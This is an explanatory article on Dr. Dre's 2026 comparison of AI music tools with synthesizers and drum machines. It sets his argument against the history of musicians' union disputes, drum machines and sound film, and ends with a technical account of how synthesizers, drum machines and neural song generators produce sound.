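# Dr. Dre's comparison of AI music with synthesizers

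## What Dr. Dre said and what his argument is

Dr. Dre, the American rapper and record producer, compared AI in music with drum machines and synthesizers in an interview that The New York Times published on 23 August 2026. He said he uses AI in his own productions, and that people who oppose it sound like the people who would have opposed those instruments when they were new. Jimmy Iovine, a record executive who has worked with him since the early 1990s, joined the interview and was, if anything, more enthusiastic about AI.

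Other musicians had already made similar comparisons. Stereogum noted that the electronic act Two Shell had made the same one. According to Tom's Guide's *I think the only people that see it as a threat*, the rapper Tyga has likened AI to Auto-Tune, the pitch-correction software that some people rejected at first. Dre's comparison is somewhat more credible because he made his name with synthesizers.

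A synthesizer makes sound electronically from settings and notes that the player chooses. A drum machine plays percussion sounds in a pattern that the user programs. In music, "AI" can mean anything from software that sorts files to song generators such as Suno and Udio, which produce finished audio from a text description, lyrics or an uploaded recording. Song generators are trained on large collections of existing recordings, called training data, and most lawsuits over AI music are about whose recordings were used.

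Organisations that give awards and compile charts have had to define that loose word more precisely. They usually distinguish AI-assisted music, which people made using AI for part of the work, from fully AI-generated music, in which an AI system produced every audible part. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, considers AI-assisted music but refuses purely AI-generated music, according to Mix's *Dr. Dre, Jimmy Iovine Advocate for Use of AI Tools* (2026). It also rejects AI-only vocals. ARIA, the Australian recording industry's trade body, confirmed a similar rule within days of the interview. The Music's *Dr. Dre* reported that wholly generated tracks cannot enter ARIA's charts, while recordings that use generative AI in a "supporting role" can.

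### The interview

According to Stereogum, Dre arrived late to the discussion of AI, when Iovine was partway through defending it. "I'm very pro-AI in music creation," Iovine had told the Times. "I don't see the downside at all." He granted that there would be some "crappy music" but said there is crappy music now. His main claim was that "in the studio, when gifted people have AI, they're going to make better records." He blamed public hostility to AI on the companies that make it, which he said have "terrible communication skills".

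After Iovine brought him up to date, Dre said he did not see AI as a threat. "I think the only people that see it as a threat," he said, "are the people who have trouble creating." He recalled telling people who were against AI, a few days earlier, that they sounded like someone who "would have been against the drum machine" when it was new. For the Times he added, "Or synthesizers, right?" He called AI "a new tool for creativity" and said some people "are afraid of learning new things".

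Asked whether he uses AI in his own music, Dre answered, "Yes, I'm using it." He again called it a tool and said he wants "to see what it would do with what I just did". The Next Web's *Dr Dre says only people who struggle to create are scared* pointed out that he did not elaborate.

Some outlets attributed the next remarks to the wrong speaker. Iovine named Timbaland, "another brilliant producer", as a fellow user and said that "there's a lot of closet AI producers out there". Okayplayer's *Dr. Dre’s Stance on A.I. Draws Criticism* and The Next Web attribute both remarks correctly. Dre replied, "That's a good way to put it," and said that these producers "just don't want to admit it". Mix prints the exchange in order. Tom's Guide credits Dre with both of Iovine's remarks, and The Needle Drop credits Iovine with Dre's reply. *Dr. Dre Embraces AI to Create Music, Criticizes Those Who Don’t*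 (Bland, 2026) states that Dre uses AI "to make beats". That may well be true, but nobody quotes him saying it.

MusicRadar's *Dr Dre has words for those who oppose the use of AI* states that Dre and Iovine both use AI, which is accurate but slightly misleading, because only Dre reported using it to make music. Dre's latest question to a chatbot was how to put on muscle while losing fat, and he learned nothing new from the answer. Iovine said he uses AI all day, and his examples were questions about democratic socialism, David Byrne's setlist, and whether shrimp or tuna is the better source of iron. His confidence about what AI does in the studio seems to come from watching other people.

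### The two men and their business ties

Dre has worked with electronic instruments since the mid-1980s, when he belonged to the World Class Wreckin' Cru, a Los Angeles electro group that relied on drum machines and synthesizers. He then joined N.W.A, the Compton rap group that made *Straight Outta Compton*. Bustle credits him with starting the G-funk movement of the early 1990s, a slow, funk-based style of West Coast rap best known for its high, gliding synthesizer melodies. One runs through "Nuthin' but a 'G' Thang", from his first solo album, *The Chronic*. He later founded the Aftermath label and has won seven Grammys. He knows from long practice what a drum machine does and doesn't do for a producer. He also benefited greatly from how the earlier dispute ended, which is a reason to check his account of it.

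Iovine also began his career in recording studios, though in rock. He engineered for John Lennon and Bruce Springsteen and produced Tom Petty and U2, among others, before co-founding Interscope Records in 1990 (Fortune, 2015). Interscope backed Dre's solo albums.

Dre and Iovine started Beats Electronics, a headphone company, in 2006 and later added a music-streaming service. Apple bought the business in 2014 for $3 billion, its largest deal at the time, and Iovine took an executive role overseeing Apple Music, according to The Wall Street Journal (2016). Dre took an official "senior role" at Apple, according to Fortune (2015). He also had a show on Apple's radio station, and his album *Compton* was first released only through iTunes and Apple Music.

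Iovine's and Dre's current ties to Apple are less clear. Iovine was still an Apple Music executive in January 2018, when he denied a report that he would leave that August (Fortune, 2018), but coverage of the 2026 interview doesn't mention a current position there. The Next Web describes Dre as chief executive of Beats under Apple, while Mix and MusicRadar mention him only as Iovine's partner in the business that Apple bought. Without confirmation from Apple or Dre, his title remains uncertain.

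Click2Houston's *Dr. Dre says AI is not a threat to music* (2026) reported that some fans responded to the interview by asking whether Dre has money in AI, but it offered no evidence that he does. His connection to Apple doesn't obviously explain his enthusiasm either, since Apple Music has announced that it will label AI-derived songs. Dre joined the Forbes list of billionaires in 2026. Three years earlier, according to The Next Web, Shamrock Holdings and Universal Music Group had paid him over $200 million for assets that included music income streams. He has therefore already sold some of the kind of income that other musicians are anxious to protect. None of this counts against his argument, but his financial security may help explain why the threat seems remote to him.

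### How much "using it" could cover

Tom Bedford, in TechRadar's *'I'm embracing it’: Dr Dre defends AI music*, observed that Dre's answer is compatible with very different practices. Roughly in order of how much of the music the AI supplies, they run as follows:

- **Housekeeping.** Companies now attach the name AI to a lot of ordinary software, and Bedford suggested that Dre might only be organising his files with it.
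- **Separating stems.** Software splits a recording into stems, the individual parts such as the vocals or the drums. Paul McCartney used this on a Beatles song. The point is to recover something that a person already played or sang.
- **Brainstorming.** Ben Camp, who teaches at Berklee College of Music, finds AI most useful when a piece is about 80 percent worked out and one thing will not come right, as Berklee's *Artistry in the Algorithms* describes. The suggestion may be a line of text, and listeners may never hear anything that the AI produced.
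- **Generating one part.** Tyga's album *$tarface*, for example, has AI-generated synthesizer elements on it, according to Tom's Guide.
- **Reworking a track.** A producer uploads a rough recording to a song generator and gets new audio back, perhaps the same tune in another style or with a fuller arrangement.
- **Generating a whole song.** A comedy writer named Hatcher, who told Fortune (2024) that he is neither a musician nor a producer, wrote the words to "BBL Drizzy" and put them into Udio, which set them to a vintage-sounding soul voice. Otherwise, he said, he would have needed a singer, a band and a studio.

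Dre's wording narrows the possibilities a little, probably more than Bedford allowed. "What I just did" means that Dre made something first, so he wasn't describing a song that begins with only a typed request. "To see what it would do" suggests that he doesn't know what will come back. That is an odd way to talk about sorting files, and it doesn't fit stem separation very well either, because anyone who asks for the vocals expects to get them. The most natural reading is that he meant reworking a track, though generating a part or asking for ideas is almost as plausible.

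What he does with the result is the bigger unknown. Suppose he plays eight bars on a keyboard, uploads them and gets five versions back. He might take an idea from one and play it himself, in which case no AI audio reaches the record. He might keep a string part and build around it, which would make the record AI-assisted. Or he might release the third version as it stands. Every audible part would then come from the AI system, so the track would be fully AI-generated by the definition above, even though he wrote the tune. His half-sentence fits all three cases, and the prize and chart rules treat the last one quite differently from the others.

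The rapper T.I. gave a slightly fuller second-hand account on his podcast before the Times interview. He said Dre had told him about using AI while producing for Bruce Springsteen and had sent him "some stuff that he did on AI", which suggests that a system generated or at least altered the audio. According to AfroTech, Dre insisted to T.I. that using AI was "still work" and that the user needs talent and "programming" to get the wanted result. Complex's *T.I. Says Dr. Dre Helped Him Look at 'Dangerous' AI Music Differently* presents this, in nearly the same words, as T.I.'s own opinion, so it is unclear whose view it is. Neither outlet quotes Dre or Springsteen on the matter.

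Dre did not name a tool to the Times or say whether anything he has released contains AI-assisted work. The Next Web noted that neither man brought up training data, or what should happen to the artists whose recordings ended up in it. Without the tool's name, nobody outside the studio can find out whose recordings it was trained on. The same question applies to modest uses such as stem separation, because developers train that software on recordings too.

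### The argument in steps

Dre told an anecdote and did not lay out premises. Written out in full, the reasoning goes something like this:

1. People opposed synthesizers and drum machines when those instruments were new.
2. Those people were mistaken.
3. AI is like those instruments in the ways that matter.
4. So people who oppose AI in music are mistaken.

Historical evidence can settle whether people opposed the instruments, but whether they were mistaken depends on what each of them claimed. A critic who said a drum machine could never carry a great record could have been wrong about music, while a session drummer who expected to lose bookings could have been right about jobs.

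The main difficulty is the claim that AI is like those instruments, because which similarities matter depends on the objection. Some people say that music made with a machine's help isn't real music. The drum machine is a fair precedent for that objection, since the same complaint applies to a programmed beat. Others object that a song generator learned from recordings whose owners never agreed to it. To answer them with the drum machine, Dre would need to show that something comparable happened with drum machines, or that it doesn't matter. He didn't say what his acquaintances had objected to, so we can't tell whether the comparison answered them.

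Dre's stated support for the comparison is the phrase "a new tool for creativity", which is weak. The remarks that AfroTech attributes to him would make a better case. A drum machine does nothing useful until somebody programs a pattern. If AI likewise needs skilled instruction before it gives a producer what he wants, then the two are alike in an important way, because the person makes the decisions and the machine carries them out. How true this is surely varies by use. It sounds plausible for a producer who feeds in his own track and discards most of the output, but much less so for someone who types one sentence and publishes the result. Dre's comparison could therefore fit his own practice without fitting a large share of the music that people are complaining about.

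A more modest version of the argument is that musicians have panicked over new machines before and their fears mostly didn't come true, so people should be slower to trust the panic over AI. This could have some force even if AI does not resemble a synthesizer very closely. But it supports only the weaker conclusion that objections to AI deserve some suspicion, and each one still has to be examined. It also depends on a fair count of past alarms, including any that proved justified, and two instruments that everyone now likes are a small sample.

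Dr. Dre's remark about being afraid of learning new things adds nothing to his argument, because it is only a guess about motive and being afraid doesn't make someone wrong.

Dre's other claim, that only people who "have trouble creating" see a threat, could be false even if AI is exactly like a drum machine. Because he said "only", one accomplished musician who feels threatened would be enough to refute it. The producer DJ Quik and Thomas Bangalter of Daft Punk are possible examples. Both have criticised the use of AI to make music, though they may dislike it without feeling threatened by it.

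Reports of the interview differ on what the Times asked Dre. In *Dr. Dre says he’s “embracing” AI in music production in latest interview*, Waworuntu (2026) reports that the Times asked about AI as a threat to musicians, while The Needle Drop reports that it asked about a threat to music. The difference matters because a songwriter who has no trouble creating could still worry about getting paid. If the question was about musicians, Dre's answer doesn't address that worry, which is the most obvious reason for saying yes.

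The claim is also hard to reconcile with what song generators do. These systems most help people who have trouble creating music, at least to finish a song, and Hatcher was delighted with his. Iovine himself saw this in 2023, when he predicted in a Consequence of Sound interview quoted by The Music that AI would be "massive in songwriting". The first use he gave was for somebody who is stuck and wants an idea. He declined then to call the technology good or bad.

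By 2026 Iovine had dropped that caution. His claim that gifted people will make better records with AI is a prediction about what happens in studios, so it doesn't depend on the history of synthesizers. It is also easier to accept than either of Dre's claims, because it covers only talented people who choose to use the tool and can discard whatever they don't like. But it doesn't justify his statement "I don't see the downside at all". The best records could improve while generated tracks become so numerous that listeners struggle to find anything else. His reply that there is crappy music already doesn't address the usual complaint, which is about how much of it there will be. Neither man is quoted naming a better record made with AI.

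## What happened when synthesizers and drum machines arrived

Dr. Dre is right that people opposed these instruments when they were new. Musicians' unions in the United States and Britain objected to synthesizers, and many drummers saw the drum machine as a threat. But the opposition was smaller than popular retellings suggest, and much of it concerned jobs. The reasons for it matter to the second step of his argument, that the opponents were mistaken. Some thought the machines would make music worse, some thought they would let people get by without skill, and some thought players would lose work.

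### The American union and the Moog

Robert Moog, an engineer in upstate New York, built his first synthesizer in 1964. Few people outside universities and experimental studios paid attention until 1969, when *Switched-On Bach*, Wendy Carlos's album of Bach pieces played on a Moog, became a hit and commercial studios began to want the instrument. Pinch and Trocco (1998) report in *The Social Construction of the Early Electronic Music Synthesizer* that Moog's New York representative sold forty systems to commercial music producers that year, and that his West Coast counterpart sold even more. Time's *Into Our Lives with Moog* listed some of the synthesizer's early uses, including the chime before colour programmes on CBS and a fanfare for Westinghouse commercials. Producers might otherwise have hired musicians for such work, so the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the union for musicians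 in the United States and Canada, had a practical reason to worry.

The musicians' union's first recorded dispute over the Moog synthesizer was with the electricians' union. When Robert Moog took one onto the *Today* show, the two unions disagreed over whose member should switch it on and operate it. Pinch and Trocco got this story from Dave Borden, a composer who worked with Moog, and they add that the musicians' union later worried a good deal about jobs.

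It is less clear whether the union went on to ban the instrument. *Analog Days*, Pinch and Trocco's later book about the Moog, says the union negotiated a restriction on its use in commercial work, which lasted for a time. Digital Music Academy states that the union "briefly banned the machines" until it created a professional category called "synthesizer player", but it gives no source. Moog's biographer, Albert Glinsky, mentions only that the union accused Moog of replacing live players. Most likely, the union limited the synthesizer in one kind of contract and relented once a member could be paid to play it. It doesn't seem to have opposed the instrument as such, since its own magazine, International Musician (1970), carried an advertisement that June for an organ with a "built-in Synthesizer".

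Moog thought the union had misunderstood his synthesizer. In a 1974 interview, he said the union imagined that the machine somehow contained every sound a musician could make, and that anyone could press a button marked "Jascha Heifetz" and get a superb violinist. He was right about the Moog. Playing a tune on the early models was hard, and changing their settings took so long that Borden's group, Mother Mallard, showed cartoons between pieces. But what the union imagined describes a song generator fairly well.

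### The London motion of 1982

*The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (Duxson, 2022) reports that the union's Central London Branch passed a motion after Barry Manilow toured with several synthesizer players in place of the orchestra he had used on his previous tour. The best-known story about opposition to synthesizers is a broader version of this event, in which the union itself banned them on 23 May 1982.

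Other accounts describe a larger event. MusicRadar's *The day the loony musicians union tried to kill the synthesiser* describes a union-wide ban, which it says was lifted in 1997. Four Four's *On this day in 1982 the music industry tried to ban synthesisers* (2026) has "delegates" voting, which suggests a national conference. Q107's *How Synthesizers Cost Jobs in the Early 80s* quotes the complaint that music was "being threatened as an artform" without attributing it to anyone. None of the three quotes the motion. A blogger at Trouve la Groove (2017) looked for details, found very little, and wondered whether the branch objected to every synthesizer or just to drum machines and imitation strings.

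A national ban probably never existed. A branch motion is normally a request to the national union, and no account cites a decision by the national leadership to adopt this one. Duxson, too, writes of a ban that the union eventually lifted. But British groups kept having hits with synthesizers throughout the 1980s, and even MusicRadar calls the ban "pretty ineffectual".

The same union did enforce a long embargo on recording library music, meaning stock recordings that film and television producers can use without commissioning anything new. *Under suspicion* (Roy, 2023) reconstructs the embargo from unpublished archives. It lasted from 1965 to 1978 and affected London session musicians, who earn their living by playing on other people's recordings. If a synthesizer ban had really run for fifteen years, it would presumably have left similar records.

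The grievance behind the motion was real, though the story has since been exaggerated. Manilow had paid an orchestra on his earlier tour but only a few keyboard players on this one, so some string and brass players lost those dates.

### Drummers and the LM-1

Drum machines existed for years before they worried professional drummers. Most of the early machines played preset rhythms and, according to Solida (2014) in *Linn Electronics Inc LM-1 Drum Computer*, sounded "like clockwork crickets". Drummers came to fear the sounds of the LM-1, which the American guitarist and engineer Roger Linn released around 1980. It let users program patterns and played them with recordings of real drums, mostly played by the session drummer Art Wood.

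Linn wanted realistic drums for his songwriting demos, according to the MIDI Association's *Roger Linn and Roger Linn Design*, and a way to work on songs in his hotel room while touring with the pianist Leon Russell. But he also knew that a machine could replace a drummer on a finished record. He told Songfacts, in *Roger Linn*, that Russell already used primitive drum machines in the studio because their steady tempo meant that even the drummer's track could be replaced later.

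The LM-1 cost $4,995, and Linn sold only about 500. The trade magazine Mix says that the buyers all seem to have been producers and composers who had previously hired session players, and that the machine put studio drummers "on the endangered species list". The LM-1's successor, the LinnDrum, added cymbals in 1982 and cost about $3,000.

Drummers don't seem to have campaigned against the LM-1 on the scale of the union disputes, and the surviving evidence of their reaction is mostly recollection. In MusicRadar's *Prince was always scared that we were going to give the Time's*, the producer Jimmy Jam, who started out as a drummer, recalls that many drummers saw the machines as a threat. He followed Prince's example instead and later built Janet Jackson's records around drum machines with his partner Terry Lewis. Jam's story ended well, however, and drummers who gave up session work are less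 likely to be interviewed about it.

### Whether the music got worse

Moog remembered that hardly anyone in the music business took his synthesizer seriously. According to the conventional wisdom, he told Pinch and Trocco, it was a novelty and "you couldn't make real music with it". Jon Weiss, who delivered Moogs and taught their owners to use them, said people had considered it "lunatic fringe". Others feared that it would outperform musicians. *The New Moog Music* (1969), an article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, asked whether live concerts would become obsolete and who would pay to hear a great pianist once a machine could do better.

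Both predictions failed. *Switched-On Bach* sold more than 500,000 copies, and people still pay to hear pianists. Shortly before the album's release, Moog played a track from it to a hundred or more audio engineers. He saw mouths drop open and thought a few of the older men were starting to cry. Sales don't prove that a record is good, and Moog wasn't a neutral witness. But the claim that an electronic instrument couldn't produce serious or popular music was about what was possible, so a few good records were enough to refute it.

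The doubters had a point about the average Moog record. After Carlos's success, studios bought synthesizers to imitate the album, but Pinch and Trocco write that none succeeded. The record industry lost interest, the market for the large studio models collapsed in 1970, and Moog had to sell his business in 1971. Moog disliked the many novelty records that carried his name. So Iovine's concession that AI will produce some "crappy music" has a precedent, although making a bad record in 1969 still took a fair amount of time and a synthesizer that cost thousands of dollars.

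Some people who loved the new instruments also criticized them. Don Buchla, a rival builder in San Francisco, wanted electronic music to sound like nothing before it, and thought attaching a piano-style keyboard was a disaster for adventurous composers. Pinch and Trocco think he may have been right. As engineers made synthesizers more accurate and better at imitating violins and horns, many experimental musicians found them less interesting. Linn also has reservations about drum machines, and MusicRadar's *Music tech legend Roger Linn* quotes him saying that he rarely listens to anything with a drum machine in it.

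### Whether skill was lost

The worry about skill is different from the worry about quality, because someone can enjoy a record and still think its maker took a short cut. MusicRadar's *It's cheating if you like for somebody who can't play an instrument* recounts a 1983 debate on the subject between Peter Gabriel, the former Genesis singer, and Ray Hammond, a writer on the future of technology. The objection was that an untrained person could press a button and let the instrument play. Gabriel thought ideas were becoming "much more critical than the technique". He and Hammond agreed that great players would always be able to do things with their instruments that a computer could not.

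Part of this fear came true. A producer no longer needed to play the drums, or know a drummer, to put a convincing drum part on a record. Linn, for example, had never learned the drums, according to Sound on Sound's *Akai MPC60 Revisited*. For many records, musicians no longer had to play a part steadily and well on the first take.

But using a drum machine well also took skill. Reverb's *Roger Linn on Drum Samples, Prince, and Unlocking Virtuosity in Electronic Music* describes how Prince detuned the LM-1 until its drums no longer sounded like drums, and programmed beats a drummer would have been unlikely to play. Two people with the same machine could get very different results, and listeners could hear who was better at using it.

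The change in skill still hurt some musicians. A drummer who had spent fifteen years learning to keep perfect time now competed with a drum machine that did it for free, and his training gave him only a partial head start as a programmer. Drummers like him lost out even if the total amount of skill in music stayed the same. Nobody appears to have measured that total, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

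### Whether players lost work

In the same debate, Hammond predicted that the synthesizer could put musicians who played more formulaic music out of a job. This fear deserves the most respect, but good numbers on it are the scarcest. Mix's figure of 500 LM-1s counts only sales, so it is consistent with either a large or a small loss of work. If each owner had used the machine to replace one drummer's booking a week, drummers would have lost about 26,000 bookings a year. If most owners had used it for demos, for which they would never have hired anyone, the loss would have been small.

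It's fairly clear that drum machines reduced work for session drummers, because the people who bought them had been hiring drummers and the machines did the same job. How much work drummers lost is unknown. Even a good count of session bookings before and after 1980 wouldn't show it, because bookings also depend on how many records companies pay for, whether a group has its own drummer, and which styles are in fashion. The size of the synthesizer's effect on string and horn players is also unknown.

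Sound film offers much better evidence, because it replaced the musicians in a whole theatre at once.

### Cinema musicians after sound film

Cinema was a new technology that created work for musicians, since silent films had live accompaniment and the larger theatres employed orchestras. In *Screen Tests*, Izod suggests that the growth of cinema in Britain gave work to musicians who would otherwise have suffered as audiences shrank for music hall, the British form of variety theatre. Then *The Jazz Singer* appeared in 1927 with synchronised sound, and theatre owners could buy the music along with the film.

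By late 1929, the trade paper Exhibitors Herald World (1929) put the number of American musicians who had lost their jobs at 5,000. At about the same time, the AFM's president, Joseph Weber, estimated 10,000 in Time's *Weber v. Robots*. Weber had a reason to choose a high figure, and neither number comes from a proper survey. A June 1930 news report, printed in Auckland Star's *Talkie Victims* (1930), said that sound film had put most of the continent's 140,000 professional musicians out of work. That would mean more than 70,000 people, which is hard to believe so soon after Weber's estimate. The report also warned that symphony orchestras in the larger American cities faced extinction, but they survived.

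About 400 musicians in New York and Hollywood studios were supplying the music for sound films, and theatres repeated their recordings 17,000 to 20,000 times. Even on the lower estimate of 5,000 lost jobs, the new studio work replaced fewer than one in ten. Those 400 musicians did well, and Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* notes that some union members in Hollywood welcomed recorded film music.

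The Depression began in the same period, but it doesn't explain the first wave of layoffs very well. *The Birth of the Talkies* reports that cinemas were doing 30 percent more business than in 1928, and that film was one of the few industries to prosper in the Depression's first years. Theatre owners were making more money while they dismissed musicians. *Labor Troubles*, a history of the change to sound, describes theatres that kept a few players on a weekly wage for about ninety seconds of music per show, at a trivial cost compared with the savings from mass layoffs. The Depression surely made it harder for the dismissed musicians to find other work, so sound film was not to blame for all their later hardship. But the loss of the theatre jobs is about as clear a case of technological unemployment as the arts can provide.

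The union spent heavily to reverse it. By late 1929 it was running advertisements in about 600 newspapers, including one that showed a robot tearing at a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. In 1930 it set up the Music Defense League to continue the campaign. The campaign cost more than $500,000, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, or about $9 million in 2025 money, according to Pessimists Archive. In New York, nearly 5,000 people came to a meeting at the Manhattan Opera House, where a union officer proposed boycotting neighbourhood theatres that employed no musicians. The St. Louis branch gave an outdoor concert so that people could hear how "natural" music differed from mechanical music.

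None of this brought the orchestras back. *Musicians vs the Talkies*, a history by Local 802 AFM, the union's New York branch, concedes that audiences embraced sound film, which also gave them the same music at every showing. The union had campaigned on musical quality, where the public disagreed with it, although its members' real problem was unemployment. In 1925, three years before sound film reached Britain, the British union's journal had already written that no organisation could stand against "public tastes, caprice, and fashion".

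The cinema musicians' case counts against the more modest version of Dre's argument, that musicians have panicked before and been wrong, because their fears proved right. Their case is also closer to AI than the session drummer's is, since a soundtrack replaced the whole performance, as a fully AI-generated song does. A drum machine replaces one part, and a producer may still hire everyone else.

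### The recording ban of 1942–44

By 1942 the AFM had a new president, James Petrillo, and faced a larger opponent in radio stations and jukeboxes, which were playing records where live bands might have played. Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry* cites a 1937 complaint that about 600 commercial stations provided fewer than 800 full-time jobs for musicians. According to Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening*, Petrillo claimed that recording was ruining the jobs of 60 percent of his members. He offered no way to check the figure, and many of those members had only ever played part-time.

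On 1 August 1942 the union's members stopped making records. They could still play live on the radio, and they later recorded discs for servicemen. A Gallup poll that year found that over 70 percent of the public opposed the ban. The ban worked slowly because the record companies had stocks of unreleased material, but one week in April 1943 Billboard had no new records to list for jukeboxes.

Petrillo didn't name his terms until February 1943. He wanted record companies and jukebox operators to pay fees into a union fund. Decca gave in that September, agreeing to pay a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record, or about 0.7 percent, and up to 2.5 percent on expensive ones. RCA and Columbia held out for another fourteen months. Jascha Heifetz, the violinist Moog later imagined on a button, left RCA for Decca in October 1944 so that he could record. RCA and Columbia signed a few weeks later.

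The fund paid union members to give free concerts, so that growing record sales would create some live work for players who were losing it. The money did not go to the musicians who played on the records. WorldHistory.us describes the arrangement as the first time a union had made employers pay into a fund for workers displaced by technology.

Congress disliked the arrangement, and in 1946 and 1947 it passed laws that stopped the union from forcing broadcasters to hire musicians they didn't want and made the fund illegal in its original form. After a second recording ban in 1948, the companies agreed to pay into an independent body instead. That body, the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), was preparing for its 75th anniversary in 2023. It traces the union's later pension and residual payments to the two recording bans.

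Union members disagree about how much good the money did. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016) complains that most of it went to small-town players who earned their living in other professions. Many big-city members believed Petrillo was using it to get re-elected. The ban may also have hurt the musicians it was meant to protect. It did not cover singers, and *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes* argues that it hastened the decline of the big bands and the rise of the solo vocalist, though the war was already contributing to both.

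Meanwhile, recording kept growing. The American Federation of Musicians writes in its own history that live music on the radio almost disappeared once the law kept the union from bargaining over standby musicians and rebroadcasts. The union had failed to keep machines out of music, but it had established that companies that profited from them could owe something to the people they displaced. Records turned out to be wonderful, but that doesn't make such opponents mistaken, because they were also asking for compensation for displaced musicians.

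### What the machines gave back

The best argument for Dre's side is that lost jobs are easy to notice, while the benefits of a new instrument arrive later and often go to people nobody had thought of. The first Top 10 hit made with Linn's LM-1 was "Don't You Want Me" by the Human League, a British group that built its sound on synthesizers. After his company failed, Linn designed the MPC60 and MPC3000 for the Japanese firm Akai, and MusicRadar credits those machines with helping to "birth hip-hop". That overstates their role a little, since hip-hop was well established by the time the MPC60 appeared in 1988. But hip-hop producers made the MPC one of their main instruments, and earlier drum machines had already given electro groups such as Dre's World Class Wreckin' Cru their sound. If the London branch had got its way worldwide, Dre's career would have been very different and probably shorter.

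The machines also created paid work. Mix reports that jobs for drum machine programmers "sprang up" after the LM-1, and the American union now had synthesizer players to represent. Borden told Pinch and Trocco that he spent about a morning making three minutes of electronic sound for *The Exorcist* and earned a few thousand dollars for it. Pinch and Trocco write that by 1990 synthesizers were a three-billion-dollar annual business in the United States.

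Much of the use of synthesizers and drum machines replaced nobody. A songwriter with a drum machine in a hotel room would not have hired a drummer for the evening, and a teenager with a cheap keyboard would not have hired an orchestra. A fair account of the job losses has to exclude those uses, and it should also count the records that would never have been made otherwise.

The reply defends the instruments well, but it is weaker as a criticism of the people who opposed them, because the new work often went to somebody else. Jimmy Jam could move from drumming to programming while he was young and had Prince as an example. A violinist in her fifties who lost a touring job to a keyboard player gained little from the later success of hip-hop. No one has figures to show that the new jobs outnumbered the old ones, either.

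The second step of Dre's argument therefore holds only for some of the opponents. Those who said the machines couldn't make real music were wrong, and those who expected skill to disappear were mostly wrong, since much of it moved to programming and production. The session players who expected fewer bookings were probably right, and the cinema musicians certainly were. The same history gives some support to people who expect to lose work to AI.

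## How a synthesizer, a drum machine and a song generator make sound

The third step of Dr. Dre's argument is that AI is like synthesizers and drum machines in the ways that matter. If the complaint is that the machine makes the music, the comparison depends on who decides what listeners hear. Synthesizers, drum machines and song generators all turn a person's instructions into sound, but they differ in how much of the sound those instructions determine and in where the rest comes from.

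### One synthesizer note

Pressing the A above middle C on a classic synthesizer sets the pitch of an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating electrical wave, to 440 cycles a second. The producer has already picked the shape of the wave. A sawtooth wave, for instance, sounds bright and buzzy because it contains the note itself and a series of overtones at 880, 1,320 and 1,760 cycles a second and upwards. The first overtone is half as strong as the note, the second a third as strong, and the third a quarter as strong.

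The wave then goes through a filter, usually a low-pass filter, which weakens frequencies above a cutoff that the producer sets with a knob. With the cutoff at 1,000 cycles a second, the note and its first overtone mostly get through, higher overtones fade, and the sound becomes rounder and less buzzy.

Finally, an envelope shapes the loudness over time, normally with four settings. Attack is how long the note takes to reach full volume, decay is how long it then takes to drop to the sustain level, sustain is the level it holds while the key stays down, and release is how long it takes to fade after the key is let go. A quick attack with no sustain sounds plucked, and a slow attack sounds more like a bowed string. For the gliding melodies of G-funk, the player also turns on a setting that makes the pitch slide from each note to the next.

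A synthesizer's circuit designer determines much of its sound, and filters from different makers sound different. But the player chooses the pitch, start and length of every note. Each knob does much the same thing every time, so someone who knows the instrument can imagine a sound and work towards it.

### A bar on a drum machine

The TR-808, which the Japanese firm Roland made from 1980 to 1983, has sixteen keys for entering a pattern, one for each step. A step is usually a sixteenth note, so the sixteen steps make one bar of four beats. The user switches each step on or off for each drum sound. At 90 beats a minute, a step lasts a sixth of a second and the bar lasts 2.67 seconds.

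A plain beat might have the bass drum on steps 1 and 9, the snare on steps 5 and 13, and the hi-hat on every odd step. The machine runs through the steps in time and plays the drums switched on at each one. The 808 makes each drum sound with its own circuits and Linn's LM-1 plays back a recording of a real drum, but neither alters the pattern.

With eight drum sounds, the grid has 8 × 16 = 128 cells, and the user decides whether each one is on or off. This allows 2<sup>128</sup> different bars, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. In the plain beat, only twelve cells are on. Leaving a cell empty is a choice only in a weak sense, since cells start empty, but a producer can add a hit there, and the machine will play it every time.

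### From a sentence to a song

Neither Suno nor Udio has published a technical report, so outsiders can't describe their systems in the same detail. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) lists the architecture of both as undisclosed. Researchers have documented several other song generators in detail, and Suno and Udio probably work similarly.

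Most of these systems first compress the audio, because a digital recording stores tens of thousands of numbers for every second of sound, too many for a model to predict one by one. A neural codec does the compression with two networks. An encoder turns the recording into a short series of codes, and a decoder turns the codes back into sound.

Modrzejewski and colleagues describe the codec of MusicGen, a model Meta released in 2023. The codec divides each second of audio into 50 frames and describes each frame with four codes, called tokens. Each token refers to one entry in a table of 2,048. The encoder picks the first entry to match the frame as closely as possible, then picks each later entry to match what the earlier ones missed. The sum of the four entries, *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + *c*<sub>3</sub> + *c*<sub>4</sub>, approximates the frame. The first entry is a rough approximation,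 and the other three are increasingly fine corrections.

The generator is a separate model. In MusicGen it is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. It has learned from many recordings to give every possible next token a probability, based on the text prompt and the tokens so far. To make music, the system draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. MusicGen staggers its four streams of tokens so that it can produce one token for each stream at every step, and a 30-second clip takes about 1,500 steps. The decoder then turns the finished sequence into audio.

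Diffusion models take another route. They start from random noise in the compressed format. The network estimates how much of what it has is noise, the system removes some of it, and the process repeats, often dozens of times. Each step covers the whole piece, so the last chorus takes shape along with the first verse. Many diffusion models strengthen the effect of the prompt by making each estimate twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerating the difference:

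estimate used = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

When *w* is greater than 1, the music follows the prompt more closely, but the results become less varied.

Recent song models often combine the two methods, with a language model planning the song and a diffusion model or a closely related model producing the sound. *YuE* (2025) describes a model that relied on tokens and predicted the vocals and the accompaniment as separate tracks. According to *YuE2* (2026), its successor first writes a score in a plain-text notation that a musician can read, with tempo, key, chords and melody. It then produces 25 codes a second that carry the musical content, and a final stage fills in the acoustic detail. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) explains that Alibaba's Qwen-Music also uses 25 codes a second and can write out a melody before it starts on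 them.

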